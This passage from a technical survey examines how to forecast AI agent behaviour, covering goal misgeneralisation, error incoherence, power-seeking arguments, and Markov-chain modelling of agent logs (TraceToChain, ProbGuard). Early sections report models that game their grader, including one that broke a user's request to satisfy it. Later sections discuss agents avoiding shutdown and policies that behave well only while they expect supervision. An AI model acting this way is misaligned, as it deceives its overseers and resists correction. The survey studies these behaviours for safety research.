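Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely to side with the grader during training. Their choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

These results count against any general claim that reward only shapes habits, because the late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. However, breaking the promise also completed the task, so the experiment does not fully show a reward optimizer as Turner defines it. One transcript comes closer. A user asked for an odd number, but the model could see that the grader rewarded even ones, and it chose to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues say they hand-picked such transcripts.

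The findings only partly support the first view. If an agent acts on its beliefs about the grader, a forecaster who knows the true reward function must also know what the agent believes the grader rewards and what it does when it believes no grader is present.

### Good performance in training, a different goal elsewhere

An agent can also learn a goal that matches the reward in training but differs from it in new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

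Better labels do not necessarily remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels that are always right. It might learn to predict correctness, or to predict what a human engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on code designed to fool the engineer.

The most systematic recent evidence comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Nothing in training determined which object an agent should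 choose.

The agents' choices were nevertheless quite consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs not used to fit them. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences a lot. A simple model of how preferences develop during training predicted much of this behaviour.

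This weakens the case for forecasting from the final reward alone, since two agents can finish training on the same goal and still have different preferences. It also undermines the uniform draw that Krakovna and Kramar assume, because the learned goals depended on visible features and training history. But the agents were still fairly predictable, and a forecaster with a record of their training could do much better than one who knew only their last reward.

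### Whether failures are systematic

If a capable agent fails because it is good at pursuing the wrong goal, it should tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether it does. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts at the same task. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. For a single software test that an agent passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is p. An agent that always fails the test has an incoherence of 0, and one that fails it a tenth of the time has 0.9. With several tests, the measure also depends on how failures are spread across them. An agent that always passes one test and always fails another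 scores 0, while one that passes each half the time scores 0.5, although both pass half the tests on average.

The study used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question or problem. On all of these tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions could explain that, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or software problem. The longer attempts were more incoherent but had similar average scores.

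Model size had a more mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned the right goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

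Critics objected to the interpretation. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model with tiny errors would still count as highly incoherent if most of that error were variance. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long chains of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible, an effect that would come from the questions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single measure combines failures with different causes and fixes.

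In comments on the first post, members of the research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. They stood by the link with task length, which Hägele and colleagues, in a revised summary, call their most robust finding. One team member also noted that the study did not measure whether errors within a single attempt resemble each other. This matters to an operator of a long run because an agent might get stuck in a different way on each attempt, then repeat the same mistake for hours.

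The study weakens the idea that one wrong goal explains most failures on long tasks, at least for models of that generation. It is less relevant to goal misgeneralisation, because its tasks had clear targets and the researchers saw no serious mismatch between the training objective and what developers intended. Brown and Young's agents, whose training left their choices open, behaved consistently.

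### The defenders' replies and possible tests

The defenders have a good answer to the objection that real agents are not optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the symmetry argument needs only a decision procedure whose choices change suitably when the rewards are rearranged, which excludes procedures that ignore their goal. Suppose an agent in the small graph goes to the resting state with the highest reward with probability 0.6 and to each of the others with probability 0.2. It misses the best state 40% of the time, but for four of the six orders of the rewards it is still more likely to continue than to shut down.

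They can also argue that training may favour goals that lead to power-seeking. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a policy with such a goal could behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would then earn high reward, so training would strengthen the goal. This account fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that behaviour can depend on beliefs about the grader, although their method does not distinguish an agent that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

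*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but points out that the claim predicts nothing in the many situations where no option clearly gives more power than another. The claim predicts more when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power, which a repair agent choosing between two patches does not have.

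The view does make predictions that one could test:

- Different models trained to the same high score should agree on actions that strongly affect the reward, and may differ on the rest. Two well-trained repair agents should both restart when stuck, but only one of them might delete the user's edits.
- In unfamiliar environments with an off switch, the share of independently trained agents that avoid shutdown should rise with the number of other places to stay, from about two thirds with two places to 10/11 with ten. If learned goals follow familiar features instead, the result should depend more on what the switch looks like. Such a test should leave out the penalty per step that Brown and Young used, because it can make an early end attractive and breaks the assumption of nonnegative rewards.
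- If an agent fails because it competently pursues a wrong goal, repeated runs from the same starting point should end in similar failures.

Optimality theory also sets a firm upper limit on an agent's success rate, which for the repair agent is 66 successes in 67 runs. If an agent succeeded in 998 of 1,000 runs, that would be strong evidence that its probability table is wrong. But success rates of 80% and 98% are equally compatible with the limit.

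## The view that a fixed policy is a Markov chain that can be computed

Supporters of this view argue that once an agent's policy is fixed, its current state determines the probabilities of its next state. They do not assume that the agent is optimal or even that it has a goal. An analyst can estimate the probabilities from logs of past runs, then calculate how often the agent will finish, how long it will take and where it will spend its time. This is more useful than an upper limit on the success rate to an operator who wants to know whether the agent succeeds 80% or 98% of the time, when the limit allows both.

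The full state has the Markov property almost by definition, but it hardly ever repeats, so the analyst has to count transitions between visible states instead. The view therefore depends on the claim that a few well-chosen visible states are close enough to Markov for the forecasts to be useful.

### Long-run shares of time

A state is recurrent if a chain that visits it is certain to return, and transient if there is some chance that it never returns. Absorbing states are recurrent because the chain never leaves them. For the repair agent, Success and Failure are recurrent, and On track and Stuck are transient. A chain with finitely many states eventually leaves its transient states for good.

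Suppose the operator hands the repair agent a new task one step after each Success or Failure. Now all four states are recurrent, and the chain has a single stationary distribution π, which satisfies

π(s′) = Σₛ π(s) L(s, s′)

for every state s′, where L(s, s′) is the chance of moving from s to s′. Under "fast, push on", the agent spends 80% of its steps On track, 10% Stuck, 8% in Success and 2% in Failure. One can check the figure for Stuck by adding up the ways to get there: 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.10.

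These shares show how many tasks each policy completes and fails in a given number of steps, which the success rate of a single run does not. In 100 steps, the policy "fast, push on" completes 8 tasks on average and fails 2. The policy "careful, restart" completes only 5.6 because it works more slowly, but it fails fewer than 0.1. Which policy is better depends on how bad a failure is.

The stationary distribution describes a run only once its starting state no longer matters. The mixing time is the number of steps this takes. It is usually defined using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. With the new tasks, the repair agent's distribution is within 0.25 of the stationary one after 3 steps and within 0.01 after 8, from any starting state. A chain that stays in the same state for long stretches mixes much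 more slowly, so a log of ordinary length may reflect where the run began more than the long-run share of time spent in each state.

For an agent with a single job, the useful quantities are the probabilities of ending in Success and in Failure, and the time it takes to get there. The stationary distribution doesn't help. A run that reaches Success or Failure stays there, so any split of probability between the two is stationary.

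### Absorption

Write Q for the table of transition probabilities among the transient states only. (It is unrelated to the q(s, a) of policy iteration.) Under "fast, push on", its rows are (0.85, 0.05) for On track and (0.20, 0.60) for Stuck. The entries of Q² give the chance of being in each transient state after two steps, those of Q³ after three, and so on. Adding these up over all steps, including the start, gives the expected number of visits:

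N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and N is called the fundamental matrix. Its entries are the same visit counts that appear in the performance difference lemma, with γ = 1. For this policy they are:

| Start | Steps spent On track | Steps spent Stuck | Expected length of run | Chance of Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
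| On track | 8 | 1 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Stuck | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.4 |

A run that is On track returns to On track with probability 0.875, either at the next step (0.85) or after getting stuck and recovering (0.05 × 0.5). It therefore leaves for good with probability 0.125 per visit, so it makes 1 / 0.125 = 8 visits on average. Each visit has a 0.10 chance of leading straight to Success, so the overall probability of Success is 8 × 0.10 = 0.8. A run also spends an average of one step in Stuck, and each step there has a 0.20 chance of leading to Failure, so the overall probability of Failure is 0.2.

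Policy iteration produced the same 0.8 and 0.4 as values, but the matrix also shows the length of the run and where the time goes. With powers of Q, one can follow the run step by step:

| Steps so far | Success | Failure | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.798 | 0.199 | 0.002 |

An operator who cuts runs off after 10 steps would therefore lose more than a quarter of the successes that patience would have brought.

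The matrix can also be used to estimate the effect of a change before anyone tests it. Suppose a fallback tool turned a quarter of the failures from Stuck into returns to On track, raising the probability of that return by 0.05. A run spends one step in Stuck on average, and a run that returns to On track has a 0.8 chance of success, so the success rate should rise by roughly 1 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The exact rise is 0.042.

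### Counting transitions in real logs

Several groups already count the transitions of language-model agents. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) did so for three models writing code in programming languages they hardly knew. Most patterns were the same across the models. For example, after exploring the documentation, they rarely submitted an answer without first running the code. One exception was Qwen3-Max's habit of following a broad search with a look at the overall structure. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) built a chain from every tool call that agents made in ten simulated worlds, and kept only states with at least 20 visits. With 20 visits, the standard error of a transition probability can be as high as 0.11, which is small enough to describe typical behaviour but too large for a long forecast.

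The number of states a log seems to contain depends heavily on how the analyst groups its entries. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) sorted the 175 raw commands of the coding agent SWE-agent into 7 categories. It then obtained a state machine with 25 states from 2,000 runs averaging 87 steps, where an older method had needed 59,510 states. It also examined 500 runs from another collection, SWE-smith. The 123 runs that failed went through a loop of editing and checking 8.4 times on average, compared with 5.1 for the successful runs.

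A chain with no memory produces the same difference, so the difference does not show that trouble builds up over a run. Under "fast, push on", failed runs of the repair agent spend an average of 3 steps in Stuck and successful ones only 0.5, because Stuck is the only state from which a run can fail. Supporters of the view can therefore accept the SWE-smith finding. Opponents would need to show that the chance of leaving the loop depends on how many times the agent has already gone around it.

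### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (April 2026) introduced TraceToChain, the most complete attempt so far to turn this view into a procedure. It fits an absorbing chain to an agent's logs and then tests whether the chain can be trusted. The underlying mathematics is old, and R. C. Cheung applied it to the reliability of ordinary software in 1980.

The procedure first finds the states. It converts each logged step into a list of numbers that record, for instance, which tool the agent called, whether the call was a retry and what error came back. A clustering algorithm starts with each step in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The program chooses the number of groups using a score that compares each step's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. Each group becomes a visible state with a label such as "plan" or "retry".

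The second stage is counting. If the logs contain cᵢ steps from state i, of which cᵢⱼ led to state j, the estimated probability of that move is

(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (cᵢ + m + 2)

where m is the number of transient states and the 2 stands for Success and Failure. The added 1 prevents the estimate from treating a move as impossible just because the logs do not contain it. This smoothing is harmless with plenty of data and surprisingly strong without it. Suppose the logs of "fast, push on" contain 100 steps from On track and 100 from Stuck, in exactly the true proportions. The fitted chain then has about a 1% chance of failing directly from On track, which never really happens. The agent passes through On track so often that the predicted success rate drops from 0.80 to 0.74. With 10,000 steps from each state, the prediction would be 0.799.

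Two tests follow. One compares the fitted chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state may depend on the previous state as well as the present one. A second-order chain always fits the logs at least as well because it has more probabilities to adjust, so the comparison uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which charges for each of them:

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of the logs under the fitted model, k is the number of free probabilities, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the first-order and second-order chains. TraceToChain keeps the first-order chain if ΔAIC is above zero. With five transient states, a second-order chain has about 150 free probabilities instead of 30, so it is chosen only if it raises ℓ by more than about 120.

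The other test compares how many steps successful runs should take, according to the fitted chain, with how many they took in the logs. It is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The chain passes if the p-value is above 0.05, meaning that a gap this large would not be unusual if the chain were right. TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both tests. Otherwise the analyst should split the logs, redefine the states or try a richer model.

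An experiment with artificial logs shows that the timing test is not enough on its own. The combined procedure accepted all 30 sets of logs from a true first-order chain. On 15 sets from a chain with second-order memory, the AIC test rejected all of them, while the timing test rejected none. A chain can therefore predict the distribution of finishing times well and still be wrong about how the agent moves from state to state. The AIC test covers only one extra step of history, so it may also miss an influence from much earlier in the run, such as a note the agent wrote forty steps ago.

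The main result covers seven agent frameworks, including ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT. For each framework, the researchers fitted a chain to 200 of 400 runs and used it to predict the other 200. They compared the predicted and observed shares of runs that had succeeded by each step, up to step 50. The largest gap for any framework was 0.053, and the median of the seven frameworks' largest gaps was 0.048. All seven chains passed the timing test, with p-values of at least 0.776. An observed share from 200 runs has a standard error of up to 0.035, so much of the gap may be sampling noise.

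However, the researchers generated those runs from absorbing Markov chains whose structure imitated the seven frameworks, rather than with a language model. They then added noise to the recorded features and cut about 5% of the runs short. The result shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but it provides no evidence about whether real agents are Markov. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* acknowledges this limit and leaves real runs from benchmarks such as SWE-bench to future work, because the procedure needs consistent step-by-step records.

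Predictions about repeated runs also assume that the runs are independent. With a success rate of 0.8, the chance of five successes in a row is then 0.8⁵, or 0.33. But suppose the repair agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 0.8, but its chance of succeeding five times in a row on a randomly chosen task is 0.54. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that such hidden differences can only raise the chance that all runs succeed and lower the chance that at least one does. It suggests using the gap between the observed and predicted rates of all-success as a warning sign. The repair agent's gap would be 0.21, and an analyst who saw it should stop treating the logs as samples from a single chain.

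### ProbGuard

In *ProbGuard* (originally Pro2Guard), Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that an agent will eventually reach an unsafe state. A domain expert chooses a set of yes-or-no questions, and the answers at any moment make up the visible state. For a household robot, the questions might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for too long. ProbGuard counts the transitions between these states in past runs. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on at the next step in 31 of them, a probability of about 0.17. A program called a model checker then computes the chance of never reaching an unsafe state from the present one, which is an absorption probability.

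The main test of accuracy used a driving simulator in which neural networks and hand-written rules control the car, without a language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, ProbGuard always warned beforehand. The average lead ranged from a hundredth of a second to 38.66 seconds, depending on the scenario and the threshold, which is the estimated chance of staying safe below which ProbGuard warns. On safe runs, the false-alarm rate was zero at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

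So the estimates separated dangerous situations from safe ones quite well at the lowest threshold. Doing so is easier than forecasting how often runs end badly. An operator who reads an estimate of 50% would want to know whether such runs end badly half the time. We can't tell this from the warning times or the false alarms, because the researchers tested on separate collections of safe and unsafe runs.

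Each model was estimated from only 30 runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that ProbGuard would need between 185 and 1,016 runs for 95% confidence that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. A stronger guarantee, which also allows for transitions missing from the logs, would require from 530 to about 100,000 runs for the household robot and is infeasible for the car. The car stayed in the same visible state from one control cycle to the next more than 99.9% of the time, and transitions between states had probabilities below 1 in 100,000. In such a chain, a tiny error in one transition probability can greatly change where a run ends up, and the factor needed to account for this in the guarantee was between 10 million and 100 million.

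None of these sample sizes corrects for badly chosen states. Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a primary threat to their results, because the visible state may omit part of the history that affects what the agent does next.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Even with perfectly chosen states, the estimated probabilities will be slightly wrong. Suppose that from every state, the estimated distribution of the next state is within a total variation distance ε of the true one. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that after H steps, the predicted distribution over states is off by at most Hε or 1, whichever is smaller. Each step adds an error of at most ε, and the existing error does not grow, because applying the same transition table to two distributions cannot move them further apart.

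With ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps it reaches 1, the largest possible distance, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Over long horizons the simple sum vastly overestimates the possible error, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, because it counts some of the probability as going wrong more than once. They track the overlap between the predicted and true distributions instead. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so the error after H steps is at most

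1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ

For ε = 0.001, this gives 9.5% after 100 steps, 63% after 1,000 and over 99.99% after 10,000. When Hε is small, the two bounds are nearly equal. This is consistent with the remark in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that linear growth with the horizon is the best one can hope for in general.

Lobel and Parr also use an example with two models to show that their bound on the resulting error in value cannot be improved. In one model, a process stays in a good state forever. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of moving to a bad state from which it never returns. The two models are almost identical at every step, but their predictions for the distant future differ almost completely. An estimated chain that omits a rare, irreversible failure makes long-run predictions that are wrong in the same way.

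Supporters of the view reasonably reply that these are worst cases and many chains do much better. Errors stop adding up when a run ends. The repair agent's runs last 9 steps on average, so by the performance difference lemma an error of 0.001 in each row can change its success rate by only about 0.009, however far ahead one looks. If the agent moves on to new tasks, fast mixing limits errors in a similar way, because each error soon has little effect on the chain's later states.

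The reply is much weaker for the long runs that operators most want to predict. Suppose an agent has a 0.001 chance of success at each step, so it needs 1,000 steps on average to finish. The logs contain no failures, so the analyst forecasts that every run will eventually succeed. If the true chance of failure is also 0.001 per step, half the runs will fail, so an error of 0.001 in a single row of the table makes the forecast wrong by 50 percentage points.

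Reaching ε = 0.001 also takes a lot of data. Under "fast, push on", the repair agent stays Stuck with probability 0.60. Estimating this probability with a standard error of 0.001 takes 240,000 steps in Stuck. A run contains one such step on average, so the analyst needs about 240,000 runs.

At that point the operator might skip the chain and count successes. A thousand runs would give the success rate with a standard error of about 0.013 and no assumption about states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* accepts the direct count as the standard a fitted chain has to match for horizons already in the logs. The chain is useful for questions the logs do not cover, such as what would happen with a step limit of 500 instead of 50. But its errors are largest at longer horizons, so a convincing test would fit the chain to short runs of a real agent and check its forecasts against much longer ones.

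### The cost of ruling out rare failures

If an agent fails with probability p at each step, it gets through n steps without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000, this probability falls to 5% at about 30,000 steps. So an analyst who has seen 30,000 steps without a failure can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher with 95% confidence. In general, ruling out a rate of p at that confidence takes about 3/p steps without a failure.

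Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, a run of 10,000 steps fails with probability 63%. The 30,000 clean steps might have come from three successful runs of that length and still be compatible with a rate just below 1 in 10,000, at which most later runs would fail. To show that a 10,000-step run fails at most 1% of the time, the operator needs about 3 million clean steps, or 300 clean runs. These calculations assume the same risk at every step, which may not hold for real agents. If the risk changes during a run, clean steps from short runs may be little evidence of the risk at step 9,000 of a long one.

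Small tests reveal little about failure rates this low. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), researchers made agents' tool calls fail at random at preset rates, with up to 50 trials for each combination of conditions. At rates of 0.001 and below, none of the 90 combinations recorded a failure. An observer who saw only one combination's results could not have distinguished a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 or from zero.

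*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two hypotheses about a system, one with a failure rate p and a safer one with half that rate, using a benchmark of 520 trials. If p is 1 in 10,000, a result with no failures raises the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis by less than 3%, while a single failure cuts those odds nearly in half. When failures are this rare, one bad run in the logs gives a forecaster far more evidence than hundreds of good ones.

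Treating the policy as a Markov chain can reduce the number of attempts needed to estimate the probability of a rare disaster, which may be the best practical argument for the view. Suppose a disaster requires three things to go wrong in succession, each with a chance of 1 in 20, so that its overall probability is 1 in 8,000. Estimating that probability by counting whole disasters takes about 67,000 attempts for a relative standard error of 35%. Measuring each stage separately gives the same precision with about 475 attempts per stage, or about 1,400 in all. To get enough data on the later stages, the analyst can save the agent's context, notes and disk when something first goes wrong, and start many runs from copies of that checkpoint.

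Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the visible state records everything in the agent's history that affects the chance of each stage. Statistical guarantees for agents often depend on similar conditions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops certificates that put an upper limit on the probability that an agent completes a dangerous multi-step task within a given number of attempts, and warns that they hold only under modelling assumptions that audits do not test. For the repair agent, a checkpoint saved the first time it gets stuck would also have to represent the sixth time, when its notes file already describes five failed patches.

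## The view that memory and context can be counted as part of the state

Supporters of the third view would save the repair agent's notes with the checkpoint and count them as part of the state. They argue that any process has the Markov property if its state includes enough of the past. In the extreme case, the state at step t is the whole record so far:

h_t = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_t)

If the state includes the whole record of past steps, nothing earlier can add information about the next step. On this view, memory can make the model larger without making the theory invalid. The equations for values and absorption keep the same form but have more unknowns. The analyst usually needs far less than the whole record, and sometimes adding a single fact to the state is enough.

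### A misleading note

Suppose the repair agent follows "fast, push on" and writes a note the first time it gets stuck. The note gives the wrong part of the program as the cause, and the agent relies on it for the rest of the run. From On track, the agent's next step now leads to Success with probability 0.05 instead of 0.10, and to Stuck with probability 0.10 instead of 0.05. The probability of staying On track is still 0.85, and the probabilities from Stuck do not change.

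Let v be the chance of eventual success from On track with the note, and u the chance from Stuck. Then

u = 0.20v + 0.60u

v = 0.85v + 0.10u + 0.05

so v = 0.50 and u = 0.25. Before the note exists, the chance w from On track satisfies

w = 0.85w + 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.10

which gives w = 0.75. An observer who records only On track sees no difference between a moment with a 75% chance of success and a moment with a 50% chance.

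Splitting On track in two restores the Markov property. The model needs only one extra state, because an agent in Stuck always has the note. The fundamental matrix then gives the expected number of steps in each state:

| Start | On track, no note | On track, with note | Stuck | Chance of Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track, no note | 6.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| On track, with note | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
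| Stuck | 0 | 5 | 3.75 | 0.25 |

An analyst who didn't split the state would average the two versions of On track. The agent has no note in four fifths of its On track steps, so with plenty of data the estimated chances would be 0.85 for staying, 0.06 for getting stuck and 0.09 for succeeding. This averaged chain predicts exactly the right success rate from the start of a run, 0.75, because averaging over whole runs preserves the expected number of visits to each visible state.

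The averaged chain does much worse on long runs. After 50 steps, 0.62% of runs are still going, but the chain predicts 0.33%. It also predicts that 69% of those runs will succeed, when only 45% do. Most of the runs that last this long have been stuck at some point and carry the note, which the averaged chain cannot represent. Checking the chain only against the overall success rate would not reveal these errors.

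Recording whether the agent has ever been stuck works better than recording any fixed number of recent labels. An agent can get stuck, recover and then stay On track for twenty steps, after which its last twenty labels are the same as those of an agent that never got stuck. Including the note in the state also lets the analyst predict the effect of deleting it. If the operator deletes the note while the agent is On track, the chance of success rises from 0.50 to 0.75, assuming the agent writes it again the next time it gets stuck.

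The analyst needs much more data as more facts about the memory matter. With k yes-or-no facts, each visible state can have up to 2ᵏ versions, so ten facts can give 1,024 versions each of On track and Stuck. Seeing all 2,048 versions 100 times each takes at least 204,800 logged steps, and many more if some versions are rare.

### Replacing memory with a clock

For some purposes, a theorem makes it possible to leave the agent's memory out of the state. In *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, Derman and Strauch (1966) assume a finite environment whose next state depends only on the current state and action, but they let the agent's policy depend on the whole history. They prove that for any such policy and any starting state, there is a policy that depends only on the current state and the time step and matches its probability of every state-action pair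 at every step.

The construction is simple. In state s at step t, the new policy takes action a with probability

π′ₜ(a | s) = P(the original agent takes a at step t, given that it is in s at step t)

The proof is by induction. At step 0, each state-action pair has the same probability under both policies, because they start in the same state and take each action there with the same probability. If these probabilities match at step t, each state also has the same probability under both policies at step t + 1, because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The new policy takes each action in each state at step t + 1 as often as the original does, so the probabilities of the pairs match at that step too.

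To apply this to the repair agent, treat "follow the note" as a third action in On track, with the probabilities given above. The environment then has no memory of its own, and only the policy depends on the past. The replacement policy keeps no notes. When On track, it chooses at random between working fast and following the note, with a probability that depends on the step number:

| Steps so far | Chance of following the note when On track |
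|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.94 |

These are the shares of On track runs that have the note at each point. The policy must choose at random, because a deterministic policy would follow the note in either all On track runs at step 10 or none. Mansour points out in *The Return Function* that this is why the theorem fails for deterministic policies.

Expected rewards depend only on how likely each state-action pair is at each step, so the replacement preserves them. Mansour shows this for the total over a fixed number of steps, the discounted total and the long-run average. For the repair agent, the replacement correctly gives a success rate of 0.75. It also correctly gives 0.62% of runs still going after 50 steps and a 45% success rate among them, which the averaged chain got wrong.

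The replacement does not preserve the probabilities of whole sequences. Under both policies, 7.275% of runs reach Success at exactly the third step. A few of these runs get stuck at the first step, recover at the second and succeed at the third. For the real agent, this sequence has probability 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.0005. Under the replacement, the probability doubles to 0.0010 because the replacement usually ignores the note at that point, even if the run has been stuck. Runs that never get stuck are slightly less likely to succeed at the third step under the replacement, which makes up the difference.

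An operator watching a particular run would often want to know about sequences of events, such as whether a run that has already been stuck is likely to recover, or how often a run gets stuck five times. The replacement can't be used to answer these questions. It is also not guaranteed to match how widely a total varies between runs, because two policies can have the same expected loss even if one spreads it evenly over runs and the other concentrates it in a few disastrous ones.

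The theorem is also little help in extrapolating, because to find π′ at step 500 the analyst needs either logs of runs that reached step 500 or a model of the memory. It further assumes that the environment contains no hidden trace of the past, such as a faulty script on the disk.

Derman and Strauch were interested in optimisation under constraints, such as completing as many tasks as possible while keeping the failure rate below a set limit. Earlier work had shown that the best policy for such a problem need not be stationary. They proved that for any history-dependent policy, some time-dependent policy has the same long-run frequencies.

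The result now appears in Puterman's textbook on MDPs, and researchers mostly use it to narrow the search for good policies. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) uses it to prove that, for someone who follows advice only part of the time, advice based on the whole history is no better than stationary advice. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) extends it to actions that take effect after a delay. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) uses a version for general state spaces to study the expected number of visits to each state-action pair. None of these uses requires the probabilities of whole sequences.

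### A language model as a finite Markov chain

A language model on its own is the clearest case for the third view. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) consider a model with T possible tokens and a context window of K tokens. The state is the text in the window, so there is one state for every sequence of up to K tokens. At each step the model samples a token and adds it to the end. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out.

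The next window depends only on the present one, so the windows form a Markov chain with a finite number of states. Most entries in its transition table are zero, because each window can lead to only T windows in one step, where T is the number of possible tokens. With two tokens and a window of three, there are 14 states, and 28 of the table's 196 entries are above zero. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero entries at about 10⁹⁶³², while the model's training data contained about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

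A language model with a context window of K tokens can be treated as a Markov chain whose state is the text in the window. This chain has exactly one stationary distribution. Windows that are not yet full are transient because the text only gets longer. Every token has a positive probability of coming next, so the model can replace any full window with any other in exactly K steps. A window that repeats one token K times can also be followed by itself, so the chain is not locked into a fixed cycle. The chain therefore converges to the same distribution from every prompt.

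They also bound how fast this happens. After n ≥ K steps, the probability of being in any given window differs from its stationary value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

Here ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down, and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps.

This bound is useless for a real language model. There are Tᴷ full windows and the probabilities of reaching them add up to 1, so ε cannot be larger than 1/Tᴷ. For GPT-3 that is about 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸, and the bound stays close to 1 until the model writes more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ tokens. Zekri and colleagues illustrate the bound for language models with ε set to 10⁻⁶, which is far too large for any model with an ordinary vocabulary and window. The true convergence may be much faster than the bound, but the theorem does not show whether it is.

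They tested convergence directly on a toy model with two tokens and a window of three. They trained a small GPT-like network on a sequence of 40 digits in which each digit was 0 or 1 depending on whether the sum of the previous three was even or odd. They then varied the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable when it is high and less probable when it is low:

| Temperature | Steps to reach the stationary distribution |
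|---|---|
| 2 | 30 |
| 1 | 300 |
| 0.2 | not reached after 1,000,000 |

The rule behind the training data helps explain the last row. If a model followed the rule exactly, the eight full windows would fall into four loops, and a run would never leave the loop it started in. The windows 000 and 111 would each repeat, 010 and 101 would alternate, and the other four would form a cycle. At a low temperature the model almost always picks its most likely token, so it can stay in one loop for an extremely long time, although by the theorem it must eventually leave. An operator who watched such a run for a million steps would see stable behaviour that depended entirely on the starting text.

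### Where agents depart from this model

The result applies to a model that generates text indefinitely and takes only its own output as input. Deployed agents usually violate at least one of the result's assumptions.

In the chain of Zekri and colleagues, the model keeps generating text after an end-of-text marker, which is treated like any other token. A real harness ends the run when the model returns a final message, so each possible final text is an absorbing state. If the model always has some chance of stopping, every run of this finite chain eventually stops. As with the repair agent's single job, the useful quantities are then the absorption probabilities, meaning the chance of ending at each final text given the prompt.

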